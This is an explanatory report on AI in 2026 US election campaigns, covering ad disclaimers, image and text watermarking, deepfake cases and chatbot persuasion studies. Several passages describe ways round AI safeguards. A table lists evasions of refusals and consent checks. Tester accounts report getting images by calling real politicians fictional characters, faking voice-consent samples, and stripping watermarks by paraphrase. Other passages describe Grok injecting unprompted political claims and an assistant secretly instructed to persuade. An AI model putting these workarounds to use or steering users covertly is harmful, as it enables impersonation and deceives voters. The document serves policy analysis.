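The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI in the 2026 campaign through October 11. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the ads had run in 34 states and that only 27% carried an AI disclaimer. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads and Democrats for 12%. Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the 2024 campaign, the project had found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads.

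The $137 million is an estimate of what advertisers paid to run the ads. Most of that money would have gone to TV stations and platforms, and very little to AI companies. The estimate includes an ad's full cost even if only a few seconds of it were made with AI.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (September 2026) explained that the team found ads that used AI by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for AI visuals in ads it was already tracking. Staff then confirmed the flagged ads. The spending estimates came from AdImpact, a company that tracks ads. The count was 33 ads in May and 164 by early September, and the team warned both times that it was too low.

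The count of AI-made ads is too low because many uses of AI leave no visible sign. An AI-made handshake can replace stock footage without anyone noticing, and viewers can't tell whether AI wrote a script. The search method also makes labeled ads easier to find, so the share of all AI-made ads that lack a disclaimer is probably higher than 73%. Their sponsors didn't necessarily break the law, since many of the ads may not have needed a disclaimer.

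The gap between the parties is harder to interpret. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Fortune that Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to AI ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported that 20% of Republican consultants considered it ethical to make a whole ad with AI and not disclose it, compared with 11% of Democratic consultants. But if Democrats use AI more for scripts and background images, the count would miss much of their use.

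Gueorguieva and colleagues looked beyond ads, at the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They used software to detect AI content, then checked 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged. None had a disclosure from the candidate or from X. They found a single statement about AI on the campaign websites.

The count of 505 is uncertain. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the software wrongly flagged about one in ten of the images that were not AI-made. It flagged only 6% of the candidates' X images, so many of the 505 may have been ordinary pictures with nothing to disclose. Still, the AI-made images among them evidently had no labels. The researchers also found no overall relationship between a state's AI law and the amount of AI content its candidates used. Federal candidates used modestly less where a law was in force, but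 the study could not show that the law was the reason.

### What a disclaimer costs a campaign

Scott Brennen's team at New York University ran an online experiment in 2024 that may explain some of the silence. About 1,000 people watched ads for fictional candidates for county commission. The ads had a label based on Michigan's law, a label based on Florida's, or no label. In *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (Marketplace, 2024), Brennen said the labels made viewers rate the ad's sponsor as less trustworthy and less appealing. In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker but didn't help the candidate under attack.

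The effects were small, partly because many viewers missed the labels. As many as 37% did not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. But viewers gave lower ratings to nonpartisan candidates and those from their own party, though not necessarily to those from the other party, whom they already rated poorly. Campaigns often use ads to raise money and turn out their own supporters, so they would lose trust among the people they need most.

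A study by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation found that an AI disclaimer lowers trust even when the ad contains no AI. The researchers made two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without. They showed each version with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that approval fell sharply when the notice appeared. Larger type reduced trust more, while many viewers overlooked the smaller type. The consultants have an obvious interest in lighter rules, and the word "manipulated" may account for some of the reaction. But the result fits with 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), in which people had less trust in those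 who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required.

Voters can trust a candidate less and still accept the candidate's argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages about policy and found that AI labels changed what readers believed about the author but did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Labels are therefore a poor defense against persuasion, even if they give voters information they want.

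Campaigns that use AI deceptively may not damage their party's standing much either. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports surveys and experiments with more than 7,600 Americans, who strongly disapproved of deceptive AI use. Yet opinions of the party responsible did not fall significantly, even among its opponents. Respondents instead became more supportive of strict AI regulation.

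Together these findings give a campaign good reason to leave labels off its ads. Suppose a label would cost a campaign $5,000 in donations, and the fine for omitting it is $10,000. If regulators catch one violation in ten, omitting the label costs $1,000 on average, so the campaign saves $4,000 by breaking the law. Where no law applies, it saves the full $5,000. Campaigns that label their ads lose trust that their less open competitors keep.

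Partial labeling can also mislead voters. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labeling AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels also made people more skeptical of true claims illustrated with labeled images. If only about a quarter of AI-made ads carry a label, some viewers may assume that unlabeled footage is real.

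More precise wording might reduce the penalty for honest campaigns. A label such as "AI generated the background crowd" gives viewers more information than a general warning and is less likely to make them doubt the candidate's own words. None of these studies tested such a label in a political ad.

### How developers mark images

If an AI developer required users to label their output, it would depend on the same reluctant campaigns. It can instead mark the file when the model creates it. OpenAI now marks images with both SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, and C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata.

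Suppose a campaign asks ChatGPT for a picture of an overcrowded emergency room. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, which people can't see but a detector can recognize. The C2PA software then writes a record of which tool made the picture, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with OpenAI's private key. Anyone who receives the file with this record attached can recalculate the code and check the signature. If someone has altered the picture without recording the change, the codes won't match.

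The signed record is easy to lose. If a staff member takes a screenshot, the new file contains the picture but not the record. Many websites and messaging apps also delete metadata when they compress an upload. The watermark is part of the picture, so OpenAI expects it to survive screenshots and some other changes. Heavy editing, or running the picture through another image generator, may still damage it. The watermark also carries less information than the record, which is why OpenAI uses both.

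OpenAI is previewing a public tool that checks an image for its own watermark and for C2PA metadata. A positive result is good evidence that the image came from an OpenAI model, but a negative result proves very little, because the image could be a photograph, the output of another company's model, or an OpenAI image whose marks someone has removed. Users of open-weight models can often switch off watermarking.

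Provenance data also can't help television viewers, who see the picture for only a few seconds and have no file to check. But a platform running the ad could scan each upload for watermarks and add the AI label itself, even if the campaign disclosed nothing. Instagram already labels images from certain AI editing tools, as Gueorguieva and colleagues noted, and OpenAI has offered to work with social media companies on using these markers. For political ads, this seems the most useful thing developers and platforms could do together. The platform would still have to decide whether a picture is misleading, because the sunrise and the emergency room would carry the same marks.

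### Why text is different

Most campaign work with a chatbot produces text, and copying plain text into an email leaves no file to attach a signed record to. OpenAI's account of its 2026 election safeguards describes provenance tools only for images.

A developer can watermark text by influencing the model's choice of words. In one simple method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favors words from one half. A detector with the key then counts the favored words. In ordinary writing, about 50% of words would be favored. Suppose the watermark raises this to 65%. A 300-word email would then contain about 195 favored words instead of 150, a count that an unmarked email would reach by chance about once in ten million times. A 30-word text message would contain 19 or 20 instead of 15. About one unmarked message in twenty would reach that level by chance,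 so a detector strict enough to avoid false accusations would miss most marked messages.

Editing weakens the signal further. If the campaign rewrites half of the 300-word email, the share of favored words falls to around 57%, and roughly one ordinary email in 200 would have a share that high. Asking a different model to paraphrase the whole email would remove most of the signal. Google has built a text watermark for its Gemini models. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had also developed one but had not released it, partly because rewording could defeat it and partly because it might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

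Software that looks for the style of AI writing needs no watermark, but it also has trouble with short texts. Gueorguieva and colleagues had to exclude anything under 70 tokens, or about 50 words, which would rule out many campaign texts. These methods would not be reliable enough to label fundraising messages automatically.

### A public record of campaign use

No AI developer appears to publish anything like an ad library for campaigns' use of its models. OpenAI's abuse reports cover the people it has caught and leave out ordinary campaigns. Voters and journalists therefore can't look up whether a candidate uses ChatGPT or Claude, or for what.

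Campaign finance reports fill a little of this gap. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates in their data who reported spending on AI tools, including 14 who paid OpenAI and one who paid Anthropic. But campaigns may list AI software together with other technology, free accounts don't appear, and a record of a payment to a consultant doesn't show which tools the consultant used. Brookings' *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* proposed making campaigns report their vendors' ad spending, and a similar rule could cover vendors' spending on AI.

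A developer could start with a list of the registered committees and campaign vendors among its business customers. An entry might give a committee's official number, the month, a spending range such as $500 to $1,000, and uses such as "fundraising emails" and "translation". The list would contain much less than an ad library, as the table shows.

| Information | Facebook's ad library | A possible record of campaign use | Main difficulty for the developer |
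|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Payer's name | Name and official number of the committee or vendor | Staff may use personal accounts |
| Message | The finished ad | Type of use only | It can't tell which draft the campaign used |
| Money | Spending range for each ad | Monthly spending range | A large volume of text can cost very little |
| Audience | Views by place and demographic group | Nothing, unless the model also sends the messages | It rarely sees distribution |
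| Timing | Dates the ad ran | Month of use, published after a delay | Opponents could infer plans |

Publishing the conversations themselves would be a serious mistake. They could contain donors' names, voters' personal details or a volunteer's private opinions, and removing a name doesn't always hide who someone is, especially in a town council race with three candidates. Even a list of customers could reveal the politics of a person who runs a campaign from a personal account. Limiting the list to registered committees and companies would avoid much of this, and federal committees already have to report their larger payments.

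Campaigns could also object that a record would expose their strategy. For example, a developer's record showing in September that a Senate campaign had suddenly begun translating material into Vietnamese would help the campaign's opponent. Publishing the record after the election would protect the campaign, but the record would then be useful only to researchers, not voters. The case for secrecy is weaker for a campaign chatbot because the public already uses it, and its developer could reasonably list it while it is running.

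Researchers could get more detail under stricter conditions. In February 2021 Facebook gave academics access to targeting information for more than 1.65 million political ads from the three months before the 2020 election, through a system with privacy protections (Facebook, *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads*, 2021). An AI developer could likewise let approved researchers study categories of campaign requests after an election, without letting them export the conversations. This access would need more protection than Facebook's data did, because a request to a chatbot can reveal much more than an ad's targeting settings.

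The greatest practical difficulty is getting campaigns to identify themselves. If voters distrust candidates who disclose AI use, a campaign may prefer to use a personal account or an open-weight model rather than be listed publicly. Facebook's 2018 system gave advertisers a reason to identify themselves, because only verified accounts could run declared political ads. An AI developer could similarly allow bulk campaign messages only from accounts that agree to appear in the public record. OpenAI has the most room to offer this because it now refuses such messages from everyone.

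## Preventing impersonation of candidates

A disclosure rule lets a fake recording of a candidate circulate as long as it carries a notice. An AI developer can also try to prevent people from making the recording. The developer has more information for judging such a request than it has for a speech or a fundraising email, because the request usually involves a real person's name, face or voice, and whether that person agreed is a question of fact.

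### Five chances to stop a fake

Suppose someone wants a fake recording of a state senator announcing that she will close the local hospital. They can have a chatbot write the script, then give it to a voice tool along with a minute of the senator's speech from a committee hearing. The tool returns an audio file of the script read in her voice, which they can post or play to voters over the phone.

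The developer of a voice tool receives both the text and the voice sample, so it can reject either before it generates any audio, while a platform can act only after the audio file exists.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | How a user can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the request | The developer of the chatbot, image tool or voice tool | Hide the purpose, or call the person a fictional character |
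| Blocking listed names, faces or voices | The developer, which also chooses the list | Pick someone who isn't on it |
| Checking consent | The developer | Tick a box falsely, if the tool requires nothing more |
| Provenance data | The developer adds it, and platforms decide whether to look for it | Strip it out, or use a tool that doesn't add it |
| Removal after posting | The platform, often after a complaint | Post the file again, or send it by phone or private message |

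The first three safeguards are of little use against someone running an open-weight model privately, and the last two come late. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted an image that appeared to show a female version of James Talarico, the state's Democratic candidate for the US Senate. PolitiFact (2026) reported that Google's Gemini identified most or all of the image as edited or generated with AI. This helped reporters, but only after the governor had published the image.

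### Rules on faces and voices

OpenAI has changed its rules on images of real people more than once. In 2024 its image tool blocked requests to depict them, including politicians. In March 2025 the company began allowing images of public figures unless they opted out. That July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit images of real people without their explicit consent and not to create images to impersonate anyone. The OpenAI usage policies also prohibit using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. That rule would seem to allow an obvious caricature.

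OpenAI's video tool, Sora, moved in the other direction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* reported that Sora 2 launched with a system that let celebrities opt out, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a switch to opting in after many inappropriate videos appeared. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* said the company took measures to block public figures unless they had set up a "character", a stored likeness whose owner decides who may use it and can withdraw permission. The check on uploaded photos was weaker, because users only had to attest that the people shown had consented, according to Digital Watch's March 2026 report *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

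OpenAI added another rule on October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms. When someone requests an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, OpenAI returns a cartoon instead of a realistic picture. The company reasoned that people might mistake a realistic scene for documentary evidence, while a cartoon still allows social commentary. The rule is about events, such as ballots in a dumpster, so it would not obviously cover a picture of a candidate accepting an envelope of cash, which falls under the likeness rules.

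Google's policy for its models prohibits impersonating someone to deceive others without explicit disclosure. A realistic fake of an opponent, made without the opponent's consent, could therefore comply with Google's policy but not OpenAI's if it carried an explicit label that viewers could easily miss. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy prohibited violating a person's right of publicity but had no rule specific to candidates. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had broader restrictions in 2024. Its terms prohibited images for political campaigns, and that March it blocked requests naming Joe Biden or Donald Trump. ElevenLabs, whose tools clone voices, introduced a list of "no-go voices" in early 2024, starting with candidates for US president and British prime minister.

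### What testers got through

ChatGPT refused 250,000 requests for images of politicians in the month before the 2024 election. That count doesn't measure how well the safeguard worked, because it leaves out the requests that succeeded. If users made 251,000 requests in total, fewer than one in 200 succeeded, but if they made 500,000, half did. Someone who keeps rewording a request and succeeds on the tenth try also adds nine refusals to the count and still gets the image. The total would also include many harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card with Trump on it.

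Outside testers can calculate a success rate because they know how many requests they made. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image tools (ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator, Midjourney and Stability AI's DreamStudio) with 40 prompts each for misleading election images. The tools complied in 41% of the 160 tests, and Midjourney complied in 65% of its 40. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator refused every request for a picture of a candidate, but they more often produced scenes suggesting fraud, such as ballots in the trash. OpenAI's cartoon rule, which came more than two years later, addresses this second kind of image.

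The group tested voice tools that May and got worse results. It used six tools to try to make eight politicians, from Biden to Emmanuel Macron, each say five false things, and judged 193 of the 240 clips convincing, or 80%. ElevenLabs had a list of blocked voices that covered the American and British politicians but not those from the EU. Some tools required a fresh voice sample as proof of consent, which the researchers produced with another cloning tool.

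Later tests suggest that developers were slow to fix the consent problem. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, required little more than a ticked box. A month later, CBC News tested ChatGPT's new image generator on Canadian politicians. It refused some direct requests, but when reporters uploaded photos of Mark Carney and Jeffrey Epstein and described them as fictional characters, it generated an image of the two men together in a nightclub. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims and got 16. That test covered false news in general and was only partly about politicians. All three tests are more than a year old, and the companies have changed their products since, so the results are poor estimates of today's failure rates. The methods are still useful, and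 developers could rerun the tests before each release with local candidates added.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice said "What a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to save their votes for November. *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden* (Keith, 2024), an NPR story, covers the state's investigation. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had also worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the call.

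Audio analysts traced the voice to ElevenLabs, and the company reportedly suspended the account. At the time, its safety guidance allowed people to clone a voice without permission for some noncommercial purposes, including political speech that contributed to public debate. Kramer's call was a poor fit for that exception because it told people not to vote and hid who was behind it. The script alone was enough reason to refuse the request, regardless of whose voice the user had uploaded. A list of blocked voices would also have caught it, since the president's voice would be an obvious one to include.

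Once the calls went out, no platform could remove them or review a complaint about them. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. At his criminal trial, Kramer's defense argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not recognized it. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

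### Governor Healey's "radio ad"

Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, posted a fake radio ad on Instagram on January 20, 2026, the day Governor Maura Healey began her reelection campaign. An AI version of Healey's voice boasted of high electricity rates, "thanks to me for slapping on excessive fees to fund my climate agenda", and of employers closing. WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026) reported that Shortsleeve's campaign confirmed using AI and called the ad a parody.

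Journalists disagreed about how convincing the AI-generated voice in a Massachusetts attack ad was. NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026) described "an almost imperceptible robotic tinge", while Deehan's *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races* (2026) called the voice "pretty obviously artificial". OpenAI's rule depends on whether a fake could confuse people, and Google's on whether it was meant to deceive them. Company reviewers will sometimes disagree, too, about how a fake sounds to listeners.

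The ad didn't mention AI. Its caption signalled the parody by introducing the ad as what Healey's ads might sound like "if she was honest". If someone saved the clip and sent it to a friend, the friend would hear the voice without seeing the caption. A developer that allows parody could reduce this problem by adding a spoken notice to the start of the file.

Massachusetts had no rule that applied to the ad. Its campaign finance law required disclosure of spending on ads but didn't address AI, and a bill then before the state senate would probably not have covered the ad either. According to WBUR, the bill defined deceptive material as false information about matters such as voting dates or endorsements, and exempted satire. The state Democratic Party could do little more than accuse Shortsleeve of creating "alternative realities".

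### Ken Paxton's fake Talarico

The third case involved more money and a more realistic fake. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released an ad called "King James", in which an AI-generated Talarico rewrote the Bible, beginning with "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) found that the campaign had taken fragments of Talarico's real remarks, changed some of the wording and joined them into a speech he never gave. The fake Talarico called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", as the real one once had, but the ad left out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus' teachings more radical than any political philosophy. Gore's *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (2026) likewise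 found that several of the statements were real but lacked context.

Paxton put his name on the ad and disclosed that it used AI. But Dale Leal (2026) pointed out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the notice appeared only at the 20-second mark. Anyone who scrolled past after ten seconds would have seen a realistic likeness of Talarico and no notice.

If the campaign had used OpenAI's tools, it would have broken the rule against using a person's likeness without consent, and probably the ban on scaled campaign messaging, which covers "visual assets" as well as text. The late notice would make it a closer call under Google's policy. FOX 26's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* reports that Texas's deepfake law didn't apply because it covers state races, not federal ones. OpenAI supports a federal bill that would prohibit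 knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Bernard observed that the bill doesn't appear to place any burden on the companies whose models produce such content.

Talarico said the ad contained lies about him and that he had tried to ban such fakes as a state legislator. He won the election, becoming the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate race since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His win is very little evidence of the ad's effect, since more than $500 million of advertising had gone into the race by late October.

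### When the campaign makes the fake

Kramer hid behind a fake caller ID. The other two fakes came from candidates who were willing to be known as the source, and by 2026 this was common. *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) describes a deepfake from Senator John Cornyn's campaign that showed a primary rival, Wesley Hunt, parading a small Pomeranian around. The video, which the consulting firm FP1 Strategies said it made in a day, won four Reed Awards, which are among the industry's main prizes. A developer that prohibits this kind of work could use the list of winners to identify some violators.

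Identity checks, which did much to limit political ads on Google in Cyprus, don't help here because everyone knows who the advertiser is. A consent rule does help, since Hunt would not have approved the Pomeranian ad. It also spares the developer from judging how accurate an ad is. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee used a deepfake of James Talarico to read posts he had written, and the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) called it the latest of several such ads about Democrats. In New Jersey, Bill Spadea had an AI voice speak an old quotation from Jack Ciattarelli, his rival for the Republican nomination. To enforce a rule against false statements, a reviewer would have to compare every line with the record and decide how much context a quotation needs, whereas a consent rule only requires the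 reviewer to ask whether Talarico or Ciattarelli agreed.

A consent rule is hard to apply to satire, which rarely has its target's consent. A viral 2026 video showed the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman fighting California's political establishment. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, suggested that the video may have set the tone for the year's AI content. Nobody would mistake it for news footage, but a strict consent rule could still block the depictions of the politicians who appear alongside Pratt. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected that a Texas bill targeted core political speech. The bill would have made it a crime to publish deceptive AI media within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A developer's refusal carries no criminal penalty, but the objection still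 has some force if the most popular tools all refuse to depict politicians.

An exemption for satire has the opposite problem, because campaigns can claim it for any ad, as Shortsleeve did. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that a Republican campaign for governor of New York did the same after Democrats asked election officials to investigate its AI ad. Reviewers would do better to judge the picture than its stated purpose. If a viewer could mistake it for a recording of something that happened, the developer could require consent or return a cartoon, as OpenAI now does with election interference. Paxton's ad could still have made its argument without looking real. A cartoon won't remove all of the effect. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that people may keep their bad feelings about a politician even after recognizing that a video is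 fake. But the same is true of editorial cartoons, which few people want to ban. Audio has no standard equivalent of a cartoon, so a spoken notice may be the best substitute.

### Candidates who clone themselves

A ban on all realistic depictions of politicians would also stop politicians from using their own likeness. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress from Virginia, lost much of her ability to speak because of a neurological disease, and in 2024 she addressed the House in a voice that ElevenLabs had cloned from her old speeches. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, sent residents robocalls in which his cloned voice spoke languages he doesn't speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish.

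Consent determines whether there was impersonation in both cases, but a listener could still have thought that Adams spoke Yiddish. A developer can address this with an ordinary disclosure rule. The developer also needs to confirm that the person giving consent is the candidate. It could ask the person to read a randomly chosen sentence on camera, which is harder to fake than a ticked box, though the Center for Countering Digital Hate's workaround with a second cloning tool suggests that a voice recording alone isn't enough. Permission should be easy to withdraw, because a staff member who leaves for a rival campaign may still have the login.

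### Famous names and local ones

Lists of blocked names tend to cover well-known politicians. OpenAI's 2024 count of refused requests covered only five politicians, all nationally known. The United States has about 500,000 elected officials, and most would never appear on such a list, so protection is weakest for little-known candidates.

A longer list of names would help only a little. A developer could import the names of all registered candidates, but a town council candidate called John Smith shares his name with thousands of people, and the tool would have to refuse pictures of all of them. An image model has also probably never learned what this John Smith looks like, so a user making a fake has to upload his photo and can leave out his name. For local candidates, the safeguard therefore has to work on the uploaded face or voice.

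YouTube's likeness detection tool, which Bernard reported is now open to politicians, checks finished videos. To enroll, a person submits an identity document and a short video of their face. Software then searches new uploads for that face and shows the person any matches, which they can ask YouTube to remove. YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire before deciding. A county commissioner who enrolls gets the same search as a senator, which is an advantage over a list of names.

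The tool would have made less difference in the three cases. The Biden call was not on YouTube. The tool would also have missed Shortsleeve's ad, because at launch it searched for faces but not voices. Talarico could have used it to find copies of "King James", but YouTube might well have left up a political ad that its sponsor had signed and labeled.

A developer could run the same check earlier, when someone uploads a photo or voice sample. Candidates could enroll for protection, and the tool would refuse to make realistic fakes from any upload that matched an enrolled candidate. The developer would have to store candidates' biometric data and compare every user's uploads with it, including family photos. OpenAI's policies prohibit customers from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Enrolled candidates would have consented, but the people in the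 family photos would not have.

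## Limiting the model's own political persuasion

A chatbot can change a voter's mind without impersonating anyone. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of how a company might steer its users. No advertiser had paid for the claims, so ad rules about payers, targeting and disclaimers would not have applied.

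The platforms' experience still helps a little when a campaign instructs a model to persuade voters, because the developer can close the account of the campaign or its vendor. It helps much less with an ordinary assistant's own answers to voters. How strict a developer should be depends partly on how much a chatbot can change people's views, and political ads are the obvious comparison.

### Removing political ads in 2020

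When Jack Dorsey banned political ads from Twitter, he warned that internet advertising could influence votes that affect millions of lives. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested whether political ads had such an influence during the 2020 presidential election in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for the last six weeks of the campaign. Meta took part in the study but could not block its publication.

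In an experiment on Facebook, users whose feeds stayed the same saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads from other users' feeds had no detectable effect on their political knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations, or views of Donald Trump and the election's legitimacy. The study was large enough to rule out a change in Trump's favorability of more than 0.024 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Removing only the ads that campaigns had targeted using uploaded lists and similar data also had no detectable effect.

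One likely reason is that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads these users saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The participants were volunteers, and most Americans had firm opinions of Trump by late September 2020, so ads might do more in a lower-profile race. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of Facebook ads gained a candidate as many as 30 votes, compared with an earlier estimate of about six for television, so ads could be worth their price to a campaign even if they had very little effect on the electorate as a whole.

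### Conversations that changed opinions

Two studies published in December 2025 found much larger effects from talking to a chatbot. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans each spend about six minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections.

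Accounts differ on which American voters the chatbots moved more. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of a traditional ad, and that likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points toward Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports almost four points for Harris voters and 2.3 for Trump voters, and adds that the conversations seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

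The other study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, covered political issues in Britain. Its finding that personalization added less than half a point was reassuring, but several others were less so. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

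Both studies suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

In the British study, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive methods would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, suspects that a model told to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

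The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A developer could therefore require accuracy without making an honest campaign's chatbot much less effective, but the requirement would do little to limit persuasion itself.

The British study also showed that a persuasive chatbot needs little computing power. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one that the second model rated most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, as much as an unmodified GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign could run a model of that size on a laptop.

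### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

An experiment can measure the effect of a persuasive conversation only if the conversation takes place. The researchers in these studies paid people to take part, chose the topic and asked for opinions immediately afterwards. Nature Asia (2025) noted that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Those participants also heard from only one side, whereas a voter in a real campaign might see the opponent's reply that evening. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges, although they could leave after two and still be paid.

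Velez and colleagues tried to measure persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code and make images, and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

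Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion changed it by about one.

The main reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the biased version never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the home page. But people who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded than those who had fewer. A passing mention is also a weak argument. The secret version devoted a median of 54 words to the policy in each relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

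Participants who used the biased assistant rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably gain more influence at first and then lose users.

The experiment may still underestimate what a determined developer could do. Velez and colleagues only changed the assistant's instructions, but a company could also train its model to persuade. In most other respects they made persuasion easier than it would be in an election, because they paid people to keep using the assistant and chose a policy few Americans have firm views on. The result is good evidence that covert steering through everyday chats is difficult, but much weaker evidence that persuasion is difficult when voters start a political conversation themselves or campaigns start one with them.

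### Campaign texts that answer back

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", but he used chatbots to text voters. He called this probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns were trying such tools, which can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and are sometimes used to try to change their minds.

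A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Deseret News (2026) reported that Convos bases its chatbots entirely on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign.

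By the vendors' own figures, the effect might be much smaller than in a paid experiment. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters who favor its opponent, rates in the middle of those ranges would produce 7,500 replies and about 1,100 long conversations. If these conversations changed one vote in ten, roughly the effect on voting intentions in Canada and Poland, the campaign would gain about 110 votes. If only a third of the effect lasted a month, the campaign would keep fewer than 40 of them.

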